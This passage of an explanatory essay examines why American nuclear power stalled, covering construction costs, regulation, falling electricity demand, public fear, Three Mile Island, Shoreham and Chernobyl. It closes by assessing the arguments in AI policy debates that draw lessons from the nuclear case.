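Both groups also object to leaving out interest, which made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. Investors have to count interest, but including it would probably strengthen the original paper's case about why costs rose in some countries and not in others. Slow builders pay the most interest, and American reactors took 9.3 years to build on average, compared with 4.9 in South Korea, so the cost gap between the two countries would widen.

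Gilbert and colleagues cite a separate study of 180 reactors in which more than 97 percent went over budget. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, 13 percent for coal, gas and other thermal plants, and 1 percent for solar farms. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, reply that this confuses the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. The two are different, since an overrun can just mean that the first estimate was too low. But dams also go badly over budget with no nuclear regulator supervising them, so big projects built on site must overrun for other reasons too. Nuclear plants still had larger overruns than dams, and far larger ones than other thermal plants.

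The critics are right to reject the paper's claim that nothing about the technology makes costs rise. Costs rose in Canada, West Germany and India, and also in Japan, where reactors begun in the 1970s mostly cost $1,300 to $2,400 per kilowatt and later ones $2,200 to $5,700. The paper's more modest claim, that the technology can't explain the American increase by itself, holds up better, because costs didn't rise anywhere else as they did in the United States.

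### China

For *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected construction costs for Chinese plants from public sources. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while US costs rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s. Chinese reactors usually take five to six years to build.

Liu and colleagues attribute China's lower construction costs mainly to replacing imported parts with Chinese ones. China first bought foreign reactors and made the simple components itself. From 2005 it began making difficult ones, including reactor cores, and built about 30 reactors of two domestic types. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imports. The plants with the most domestic content were also the cheapest per kilowatt.

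That correlation has the same weakness as the American regressions. Domestic content rose over the same years in which China gained experience and built larger plants, so some of the apparent savings from domestic parts will be due to experience and plant size. The costs are also hard to verify. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently audited figures from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing, and state-owned companies that borrow cheaply and buy from each other may not record costs the way an American utility would.

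Still, construction times are easier to observe, and they are consistent with the low costs. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, China added more advanced safety features to its reactors, yet Liu and colleagues found no surge in cost like the American one after Three Mile Island. Stricter safety requirements don't have to make reactors ruinously expensive if a country settles them before it starts the next plant.

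| Country | Average construction time | Overnight cost per kilowatt, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 years | rose 7 to 14 times, depending on the plants compared |
| France | 6.5 years | rose 1.5 to 3.5 times, depending on the source |
| Japan | 4.1 years | fell at first, then rose from the 1980s |
| South Korea | 4.9 years | fell by 40 to 50 percent (utility's figures) |
| China | usually 5 to 6 years | halved, then roughly level |

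The first four construction times come from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel.

### Repetition and a single buyer

France, South Korea and China all had a few reactor designs, steady orders, and state-owned companies that bought and often built the plants. The Breakthrough Institute notes that one Korean company designs, builds, owns and runs every reactor in the country. South Korea began with large imported models, so it avoided paying for a generation of prototypes. China has had more reactors under construction than any other country for 19 years in a row, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. A supplier there can buy a forge or train welders and expect to need them for later reactors.

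Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found in their regression that experience lowered costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. They put the saving on the second unit at 12.4 percent, although their coefficient gives about 8 percent if read as the effect of doubling experience. Experience with other models didn't lower costs and was associated with longer construction. Looser rules wouldn't explain this pattern, because they would have helped every builder, not just those repeating a model.

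They also measured how standardized the reactors under construction were, on a scale from near zero (many different models) to one (a single model). The American average was 0.15 and the French 0.47. According to their main equation, moving from the American to the French level would shorten construction by about 17 percent, which would in turn lower the overnight cost by almost 30 percent. The estimated direct effect of standardization is to raise cost, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Plants were also about 23 percent cheaper when the utility acted as its own engineering firm. That result must come from American plants, since EDF always did this in France.

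American utilities could hardly have done the same collectively. Four manufacturers sold reactors to dozens of companies, and each buyer wanted changes. A company that only ever ordered two reactors had no later project where it could apply what it had learned from them.

Repetition depends partly on regulation, however. A builder can't repeat a design if the regulator changes the requirements between the first plant and the second, and a government that owns the only buyer has good reasons to keep the requirements stable. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that having many designs slows the regulator down, because its staff have to assess each one separately. So some of the saving from standard designs is a saving on regulation. The foreign examples are much clearer evidence for stable rules than for lax ones.

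### The revival of the 2000s

American utilities planned a new round of reactors in the 2000s, and the NRC licensed fourteen for construction, according to transhumanist_atom_understander. Utilities completed two, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with heavy support from government loans. The owners of two others, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them during construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Utilities never started building the other ten.

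The usual explanation is cheap natural gas. Hydraulic fracturing opened up large new supplies and lowered gas prices by more than 45 percent, according to a 2015 economics paper cited by a commenter on the post. Gas plants were also much less risky for the owner. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel write that a company can plan and build an efficient one in about two years, while a reactor takes more than seven at best. In states that had opened their electricity markets to competition, a company could no longer count on customers to pay for an overrun. Georgia and South Carolina had kept regulated monopolies, which is probably why construction started there and not elsewhere.

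transhumanist_atom_understander thinks the financial crisis of 2008 did more damage than gas. Electricity use stopped growing, and without expected growth there is "no business case for nuclear power". This is the same problem that reactors had in the 1970s, and it must have mattered. But utilities kept closing old coal plants in these years and replaced much of their output with gas, so there was still a market for new plants of some kind. Flat demand made that market small, and cheap gas took most of what was left. A tax on carbon dioxide might have changed the comparison, but the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* concludes that a tax equal to the damage from emissions would not have made reactors competitive at recent American and European building costs.

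Vogtle units 3 and 4 have a combined capacity of 2,228 MW and cost about $35 billion, two and a half times the original estimate of $14 billion. Pielke gives the overnight cost as about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars, which comes to $24 billion, so interest and other financing costs probably account for most of the remaining $11 billion. Construction took 11 years, according to the news article *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late.

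Pielke summarises the Department of Energy's findings on what went wrong. Construction started before the engineering was complete. Factory-built modules arrived late or unfinished, and between 40 and 80 percent of some components failed their tests and needed rework. Few of the workers had ever built a reactor, because the country had stopped building them for 30 years. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer placed concrete 8 to 13 times and steel 3 to 4 times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assume.

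Some of this cost came from nuclear quality standards, since a less demanding test would have passed more components. But the builder had agreed to those standards in advance, and the second reactor was cheaper and went more smoothly than the first under the same rules. In an earlier post, Pielke quotes the department's estimate that a well-executed first plant would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt. By that estimate, better execution would have avoided over 40 percent of Vogtle's overnight cost without any change in the law. The department wants more reactors built, so its figure may be optimistic.

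The NRC approved all fourteen of these reactors and twelve still failed, so a lack of permission was not what stopped them. Regulation could still have hurt them, because a review that takes years gives the market time to turn against a project, and licence requirements add to the cost of building. It may also have deterred some companies from applying. But even with a faster licence, the same reactor would have cost far more than a gas plant, in a country that needed little new electricity.

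## What public fear did to nuclear power

Expensive reactors and weak demand would have hurt the industry even without public fear, which many people still credit or blame for stopping nuclear power. Fear can stop a reactor only if people act on it, by voting for a ban, delaying a licence at a hearing or in court, keeping a plant out of their county, discouraging its investors, or pushing the regulator towards stricter rules. People in the United States tried all of these, with very uneven results.

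### Why people dread radiation

Measured by deaths, nuclear power is one of the safest ways to make electricity. In its 2023 case study *Resisted Technological Temptation*, AI Impacts, a research group interested in the future of AI, quotes estimates from the website Our World in Data of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for nuclear power, 3 for gas and 25 for coal. American reactors generate about 800 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, they cause about 24 deaths a year, while making the same amount of electricity would cause about 2,400 deaths with gas and 20,000 with coal.

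Air pollution causes most of the coal and gas deaths, so the real number depends on how clean the plants are. Most of the nuclear deaths in the estimate come from the evacuation around Fukushima, not from radiation. The nuclear estimate would be higher with a more pessimistic view of Chernobyl, where early predictions of eventual cancer deaths ran from a few thousand to over 100,000. But reactors have generated very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours worldwide, so even 100,000 deaths would add only about one per terawatt-hour, which would leave nuclear well below gas.

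In 1978, researchers asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rank 30 hazards by the risk of death. Both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking, cars and handguns, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004). Experts who ranked the same hazards put it 20th, according to Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987).

Slovic thought the public's view of risk reflected more than bad arithmetic. When people rated hazards on many qualities, he found that most of the ratings reflected two underlying ones. He called the first "dread". A hazard scores high on it if people can't control it, didn't choose it, and think it could kill many at once or harm later generations. The second was how unfamiliar the hazard is, including whether people can see it and whether its harm takes years to appear. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. People's demand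 for strict regulation depended mostly on dread, whereas experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths.

Some of the fear is older than nuclear power. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Nuclear Fear* (1988), traces it to stories about death rays, monsters and mad scientists that began soon after the discovery of radioactivity. Hiroshima followed, and then a long public argument in the 1950s about fallout from bomb tests. In a 1975 poll cited by Walker, 39 percent of Americans thought that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", and only 24 percent thought it couldn't. Such an explosion is impossible because reactor fuel contains about 3 percent of the easily split form of uranium and a bomb needs 80 percent or more.

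Other worries were more reasonable. In the 1970s experts disagreed about how likely a severe accident was. The physicist Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of nuclear power, admitted at a public hearing that he couldn't be certain the safety systems would work. An average death rate also leaves out some of what people fear. The Soviet government permanently resettled about 130,000 people after Chernobyl, and hardly any of them appear in a count of deaths.

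### What Americans told pollsters

The public supported nuclear power for most of the period when the build-out was failing. The figures in this table up to 1986 come from Walker, and the later ones from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and a second Gallup poll (2026).

| Date | Subject of the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | a plant in your community | 69% ("no fear") | 20% |
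| spring 1960 | using atomic power for electricity | 64% | 6% |
| August 1975 | expanding nuclear power | 63% | 19% |
| July 1977 | building more plants | 69% | 21% |
| July 1977 | a plant in your community | 55% | 33% |
| April 1979 | building more plants | 46% | 41% |
| April 1979 | a plant in your community | 38% | 56% |
| May 1986 | building more plants | not reported | 78% |
| March 2025 | using nuclear energy | 61% | 35% |
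| March 2026 | a plant in your area | 45% | 53% |

Pollsters asked different questions over the years, so most of these rows aren't strictly comparable. The New York Times and CBS used the same wording in 1977 and in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and found that support for building more plants had fallen by 23 points. Another pollster, Harris, found a drop of only five points from October 1978. Even after the accident, 65 percent of Americans opposed closing the existing plants, and a smaller majority still opposed closing them after Chernobyl.

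Support recovered to 62 percent in 2010 and fell again to 44 percent in 2016. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) attribute the fall to the 2011 Fukushima accident, but this is doubtful because the poll was taken five years later, when gas was cheap and new reactors were running far over budget. The 2010 peak is more informative because American utilities were giving up on most of their planned reactors just as public support reached a record high, which shows that support wasn't enough to get them built.

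People are less keen on a nuclear plant near their own home, although opposition to one fell from 63 percent in 2001 to 53 percent in 2026. Gallup also finds that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while a light in the control room made it seem that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated.

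About half of the core melted, but nobody knew until engineers examined the debris years later. Walker thinks the governor would have ordered a full evacuation if officials had known. Instead he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, while experts argued for days about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. One of its characters warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

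The containment building at Three Mile Island held. Up to 13 million curies (a measure of radioactivity) of noble gases escaped, but these don't build up in the body. Iodine-131 does build up, in the thyroid, but fewer than 20 of the roughly 64 million curies in the core got out. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people living nearby received an average dose of 1.7 millirem. The highest possible dose outside the plant was about 83 millirem. By the NRC's estimate of cancer risk, 1.7 millirem to each of a million people would cause about one death.

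An effect that small would be impossible to detect, and most of the health studies found nothing. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 1990 that cancer had risen slightly in 1982, but not in the places that received more radiation. In 1997 a team at the University of North Carolina concluded from the same data that the accident had caused leukaemia and lung cancer. That would have required much larger releases of radiation than anyone measured. The longest study followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and by 1998 about as many of them had died of cancer as expected.

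### Orders collapsed before the accident

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, and by early 1979 officials had abandoned most of the AEC's forecast for 2000. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, add that about 40 percent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat the point to warn against blaming accidents for changes in support for nuclear power. The slowdown also extended beyond the United States. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the decline in the number of new reactors being built to 1975.

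The polls strengthen this objection. In August 1975, Americans favoured expanding nuclear power by more than three to one. By November, utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they were planning or building, and the trade press attributed the delays to a lack of money. Nucleonics Week had reported in January that utilities had "no idea how to finance nuclear plants".

The usual reply to this objection is that a determined minority can slow an industry without winning over the public. Opponents of nuclear power did badly in statewide votes. In 1976 Californians rejected strict limits on nuclear power by two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar proposals. Montana voters approved restrictions in 1978, but the state had no reactors. Lawmakers were sometimes more receptive than voters. Days before the 1976 vote, California's legislature barred new reactors until the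 federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste.

Hearings suited the opponents much better, because one well-prepared person could delay a plant. In 1969 a senior partner told Myron Cherry, a young Chicago lawyer, to give the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan a "hard time". Cherry knew little about reactors but was very good at asking questions, and he went on to contest several other plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists had only two or three hundred members when it challenged the AEC over emergency cooling. Lawsuits could have even more effect, since the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 applied to every plant under construction or review. Forbes wrote in September 1975 that the movement had "certainly slowed the expansion of nuclear power".

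Some statistical evidence supports this. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compared American states by public opinion, policy and interest group activity. These conditions were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants. High wages or a slow local building industry should have affected both kinds of plant, so the contrast suggests that politics made reactors more expensive. But this is only a correlation, and expensive, late reactors could also have turned people against nuclear power.

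The timing also counts against the reply that opposition had made reactors a bad investment. Utilities ordered a record number of reactors in 1973, two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and just after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had brought the movement to national television. They stopped buying over the next two years, when electricity demand stalled and borrowing became expensive, and they cut back on coal plants as well.

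The reply is a poor explanation of why orders stopped in the first place, because utilities in 1973 couldn't know what later rules would cost them. It works better for plants already under construction. Opponents helped make those plants slower to build and more expensive, which probably made utilities less willing to order more in the 1980s. Fear can explain at most part of nuclear power's lost market share, and that loss accounts for only about 80 to 180 GW of the 1,100 GW shortfall.

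### Cancellations after 1979

The accident could still have led utilities to cancel plants they would otherwise have kept. Poberejsky and Gex point out that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. This is a good answer to Koomey and Hultman's 40 percent figure, because most of the early cancellations cost little, as the utility had not started building. A utility loses a great deal of money when it abandons a half-built reactor, so it must have a strong reason to do so.

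Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the Three Mile Island accident. They compare the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the American record before 1979, and attribute the later gap between the two to the accident. But their estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened after 1979 to the United States and not to the comparison countries.

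The estimate of 200 reactors is far too high. Utilities cancelled about 124 reactors, around 75 of them after the accident. Even if they had finished all 75, they would have needed to order another 125 to reach 200, after four years of ordering very few. With 200 more reactors, nuclear power would have supplied nearly 60 percent of American electricity in the early 2000s. The whole paper depends on similarly large effects. In its scenario, reactors become three times as powerful and the country's generating capacity grows to almost five times its present size, with no explanation of who would use the electricity.

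Many of the 32 half-built reactors had other problems. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, and utilities already had far more capacity than they needed. Washington State's public power agency tried to build five plants at three sites with three different reactor designs, and defaulted on its bonds. A 1978 law also let independent companies sell power to utilities, so utilities could meet new demand without building plants. These companies and other non-utility producers generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995.

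The accident at Three Mile Island gave investors a good financial reason to avoid reactors, which had little to do with fear of radiation. The damaged reactor had entered commercial service only three months earlier. Its owner never ran it again, and the clean-up lasted until 1990 and cost about $1 billion. By 1985 one industry leader said that no executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed".

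The owner also had to wait six and a half years to restart the undamaged reactor next door. Fear directly caused some of that delay. A group called People Against Nuclear Energy argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological stress that a restart would cause local residents. A federal appeals court agreed in January 1982, but the Supreme Court overturned its decision in April 1983. If the group had won, opponents could have used public anxiety as a legal objection to a reactor, whether or not the reactor was dangerous. But the company caused much of the delay itself. Two of its shift supervisors had cheated on their licensing exams, and it was convicted of misrepresenting the results of leak tests made before the accident.

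After the accident, the NRC mostly addressed what had gone wrong, such as poor training and confusing instruments. But its new rule on emergency planning gave nervous local politicians the power to stop a plant that met every technical requirement.

### Shoreham and the local veto

From August 1980 the NRC would not issue a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of the plant. State and local governments were supposed to write the plan, and the NRC couldn't make them do it. Members of Congress warned that this amounted to a veto. The Senate still narrowly voted three times against letting the NRC write plans for states that refused. The NRC hoped that local officials would cooperate.

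The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham reactor by February 1983, when the government of Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could work and refused to help plan one. The county had some grounds for this, since Long Island is narrow and its roads to the mainland run through some of the most crowded suburbs in the country. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county. The company offered to have its own employees direct an evacuation, and spent years arguing with the state and county about whether that was legal.

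The NRC changed its rules to allow a plan written by a utility, and licensed Shoreham for full power in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. Long Island's electricity customers paid most of the $5 billion to $6 billion cost of the plant, which had run only at low power, for tests.

Shoreham shows that a county can defeat a finished, federally licensed reactor if the governor helps, but it was a very unusual case. Fifty-one American reactors entered commercial operation after the start of 1979, nearly all under the new emergency rules or while the NRC was preparing them. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 demonstrators in 1977, and neighbouring Massachusetts later refused to help with evacuation plans. The NRC accepted the owner's plan instead, and the first reactor opened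 in 1990. Opposition could be expensive even when it failed. Before the reactor opened, Seabrook's owner had gone bankrupt and cancelled the second one.

Local opponents had more success before construction started, when a utility could move or drop a project without losing much. In the 1960s they helped stop proposed plants at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, in New York City, and on Cayuga Lake in upstate New York. But Walker reports that most of the plants ordered in the late 1960s met little or no opposition, and four lost sites are very few compared with a total of 259 orders. The threat of a long fight hurt the industry more than outright vetoes did.

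### After Chernobyl

The worst nuclear accident happened at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986. During a test, operators turned off the emergency cooling and withdrew almost all of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction. Explosions blew the roof off the building, which had no containment structure like those around American reactors. About 7 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. Thirty-one workers soon died, and doctors found about 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer among children in the region during the 1990s.

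An accident this bad, in a country with an unusual reactor design, ought to be a good test of what fear does elsewhere. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent. Makarin and colleagues looked for an effect on building in all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. For each country and year they estimated:

change in operating reactors = β × (1 if after Chernobyl, otherwise 0) + the country's own average + controls

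The coefficient β is the change in the number of reactors a typical country added each year. There is one estimate for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and one for the other 19.

| | Country averages only | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| Other countries | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

By the first estimate, the 15 democracies together added about ten fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl, while the other countries didn't slow down. With either adjustment, both groups slowed, but the democracies slowed three to four times as much. This fits the idea that fear matters more where voters, courts and lobbyists can influence the decision.

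The study has a serious weakness because it counts reactors in operation, and a reactor that opened in 1990 was probably ordered in the 1970s. The United States had 90 reactors in 1985 and about 111 in 1991, so reactors kept opening for five years after Chernobyl and then stopped because utilities had finished the last of the old orders. Chernobyl could not have caused utilities' failure to place orders in 1979. The comparison before and after 1986 also includes the effects of other changes, such as the collapse in oil prices that year. The paper is a preliminary draft, and a version based on construction starts would be much more convincing.

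*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. This partly answers the objection about timing, because an accident can delay a half-built plant immediately. The slowdown was also greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

Makarin and colleagues suspect that coal, oil and gas companies took advantage of the public's fear. They matched campaign donations from these companies to 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were no more likely than others to vote against the nuclear industry before Chernobyl, but they were afterwards, especially when the vote was close. The study compares votes by the same politician, so the pattern isn't just due to coal states electing people who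 dislike reactors. But companies may also have given more to politicians who had already changed their minds. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues.

In Italy, public fear affected nuclear power more directly, through referendums rather than hearings and rising costs. In 1987, 70 to 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and the country had closed all four of its reactors by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after Fukushima.

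People don't always oppose a reactor because they fear it, however. The blog post *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes the Bataan plant in the Philippines, which the dictator Ferdinand Marcos had pushed through amid allegations of corruption. The new government mothballed it two months after he fell in 1986. Chernobyl happened at about the same time, but many Filipinos already associated the plant with his regime.

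### Closing reactors that worked

In March 2011 a tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan and flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. The Japanese government attributes one death to the radiation, and estimates of future cancers range from none to a few hundred, according to AI Impacts. Within three days, Germany cancelled planned extensions of its reactors' licences. Three months later it committed to closing all its reactors by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

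In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of closing roughly the first half of this capacity. They used hourly records from German power plants and a machine-learning model to predict how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from air pollution deaths. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) had put the annual cost at $12 billion in a draft that people still quote.

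Even the low figure is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues compared actual output with a well-defined alternative, so their study is much better evidence than any estimate of how many reactors fear prevented. But it concerns a different decision, because the German reactors already existed and were cheap to run, while an American utility in 1980 had to decide whether to finish a half-built plant. Germany last began building a reactor in 1982, four years before Chernobyl, and AI Impacts attributes the halt mainly to rising regulatory costs.

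Japan stopped all of its reactors after the Fukushima accident and replaced them with imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) compares regions by how much prices rose, which was more where they had depended more on nuclear power. In regions with larger increases, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, far more than the radiation has killed. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not be the only reason they turned down the heating. But the estimate leaves out air pollution from the extra coal, oil and gas, so the total harm from the shutdown was probably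 greater.

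## What people argue about AI from the nuclear case

People who argue about AI tend to pick one cause out of this history. Some warn that fear and regulation deprived the world of cheap, clean power, and that nobody should treat AI the same way. Others see proof that a society can hold back a powerful technology and carry on as usual, so it could hold back AI too. Still others want governments to license frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as they license reactors.

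These arguments rest on different claims about the past. Regulation was decisive if utilities would have kept building reactors under lighter rules. It was excessive if the rules cost more than the harm they prevented. The loss from overregulation is then:

loss = reactors that lighter rules would have added × net benefit of each reactor

The warning against overregulating AI holds only if regulation was both excessive and decisive in stalling nuclear power. The case is a precedent for restraining AI if regulation was decisive, whether or not the rules were wise. The argument for licensing AI depends on neither claim, because licensing can make reactors safe whether or not it also limits how many are built.

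### The warning

The writer James Pethokoukis gives the warning in Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*, published in August 2026. His argument comes to this:

1. Nuclear power could have made the United States much richer and cleaner.
2. Activists and frightened citizens stopped it.
3. Many of the same activists now oppose AI and the data centres that run it, for equally poor reasons.
4. If they win, the country will lose the benefits of AI as it lost those of nuclear power.

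Some evidence supports the third step. The Sierra Club, the country's largest environmental organisation, still opposes nuclear power, and its web page on data centres lists almost only worries. About two hundred other groups, including Greenpeace USA, have signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres. But this doesn't support the second step's claim about how much such groups achieved against reactors in the 1970s.

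To show what the country lost, Pethokoukis asks what would have happened if it had followed through on a 1960s AEC plan for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. But the AEC's thousand-reactor figures were forecasts, made from 1972 to 1974. A thousand gigawatts of reactors running at a 90 percent capacity factor would also generate about 7,900 billion kilowatt-hours a year, twice what the country generated in 2002. Pethokoukis answers his question with a timeline written by the AI model Claude, which he had asked for an "Up Wing" history, his term for optimism about growth and technology. Because the prompt called for a good outcome, the timeline illustrates his view but adds no evidence for it.

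Pethokoukis's evidence about the present is better, but it supports an explanation based on demand for electricity, which he leaves out of his account of the decline altogether. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 12 percent by 2028. Amazon has put more than $300 million into the reactor developer X-energy and ordered 5 GW, Meta has a 1.2 GW deal with another developer, Oklo, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is restarting to supply Microsoft. These companies are paying for reactors because they expect to need the electricity. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s when they no longer expected to need it. Regulators are also loosening the rules now, so the revival doesn't cleanly separate the effects of demand and regulation.

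A shorter version of the warning, common in podcasts about AI policy, is that regulators killed nuclear power and shouldn't do the same to AI. Critics usually reply that regulation was only one of several causes of the decline. Defenders answer that Western countries can't build reactors affordably again without regulatory reform. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that regulation caused the decline.

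Expensive reactors, strict rules and public fear together account for perhaps 80 to 180 GW of the 1,100 GW shortfall. Regulation caused part of that, and the rules that changed during construction did the most obvious damage. This is a good argument against changing the requirements for projects already under way, but a much weaker one for governments leaving AI alone.

### The precedent for restraint

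Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' case study of nuclear power, shares much of this reading of history but draws the opposite lesson from it. In 2023 he asked readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. (He meant plants begun after 1978, since dozens of older projects opened in between.) The listener might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. His argument runs:

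1. Nuclear power looked like an enormously valuable technology.
2. Ordinary regulation made new reactors uneconomic and stalled them for about 45 years.
3. The country needed no police state to do this, and the rest of the economy kept growing.
4. Ordinary regulation could therefore stall AI too, and life would go on.

The second step, like the warning, relies on a history that leaves out demand. Utilities stopped ordering reactors when demand stalled and borrowing became expensive, and they finished only two of the fourteen that the NRC licensed after the revival of the 2000s. Anyone who rejects Pethokoukis's history for this omission can't rely on Heninger's either. Heninger also thinks American rules held back nuclear research worldwide, and his evidence is that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. That is roughly true of the basic reactor types, but the AP1000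 is a much later design.

The first step matters because a society that turns down something worthless hasn't restrained itself. AI Impacts tried to estimate what three countries gave up each year:

| Decision | Direct cost | Climate damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if nuclear had replaced coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| United States, if nuclear had replaced gas | close to zero | $20 billion | 2,000 |
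| Germany, closing half its reactors | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | 1,100 |
| Italy, rejecting nuclear power | €1.8 billion | no estimate | no estimate |

For the United States, AI Impacts supposes that reactors take another 20 percent of the electricity market, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. That is the output of about 100 GW, so the fleet would roughly double. One of its routes to a price starts from $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power, with construction making up 80 percent of the cost. It then cuts construction costs to a quarter, the South Korean level:

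($150 × 0.2) + ($150 × 0.8 ÷ 4) = $60 per megawatt-hour

This is about the same as gas and less than coal, which AI Impacts puts at $70 to $160. AI Impacts settles on a saving of $20 compared with coal. Multiplied by 800 million, that comes to $16 billion a year, or 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity.

The calculation attributes the whole difference between American and South Korean construction costs to regulation. But South Korea also had a single buyer that kept repeating the same designs, and outsiders can't check its figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30 percent of the cost increase for one part of a plant to safety inspections and quality checks. If regulation accounts for 30 percent of the $90 gap, better rules would lower the price only to $123 per megawatt-hour. The direct saving would then disappear, at least at the coal prices AI Impacts uses. Coal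 would still cause deaths and climate damage, but a utility doesn't pay for those.

Rick Korzekwa, a colleague of Heninger's, considers that last point the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation (*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, 2023). Most of the benefit of a reactor goes to people who breathe cleaner air, so no company had much reason to fight for it. He expects the value of AI to be easier for companies to capture. In 2023 he put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast Pethokoukis cites, now expects the four largest cloud companies to invest $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030, or nearly $900 billion a year. Not all of that is for AI, but it is a much larger temptation than any utility faced.

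Germany and Italy are better evidence than the United States that politics can stop a technology, because nobody disputes who made the decision. A pro-nuclear Italian government put the country's total loss at over €50 billion, so the figure may well be too high. Still, Italian voters refused a technology that many other countries were using. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that people who dislike AI feel powerless because they believe nobody can stop technological progress, and Italy is a fair counterexample. But Italy decided by referendum, while Heninger's argument is about ordinary regulation. Other countries also kept building reactors, so nuclear power never stopped worldwide.

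### Whether a long halt would need a police state

Heninger was answering people who expect that a long halt to AI would end in tyranny or decline. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". In the same debate, Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite ban would probably require a worldwide police state. They worry that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let someone build dangerous AI on a personal computer.

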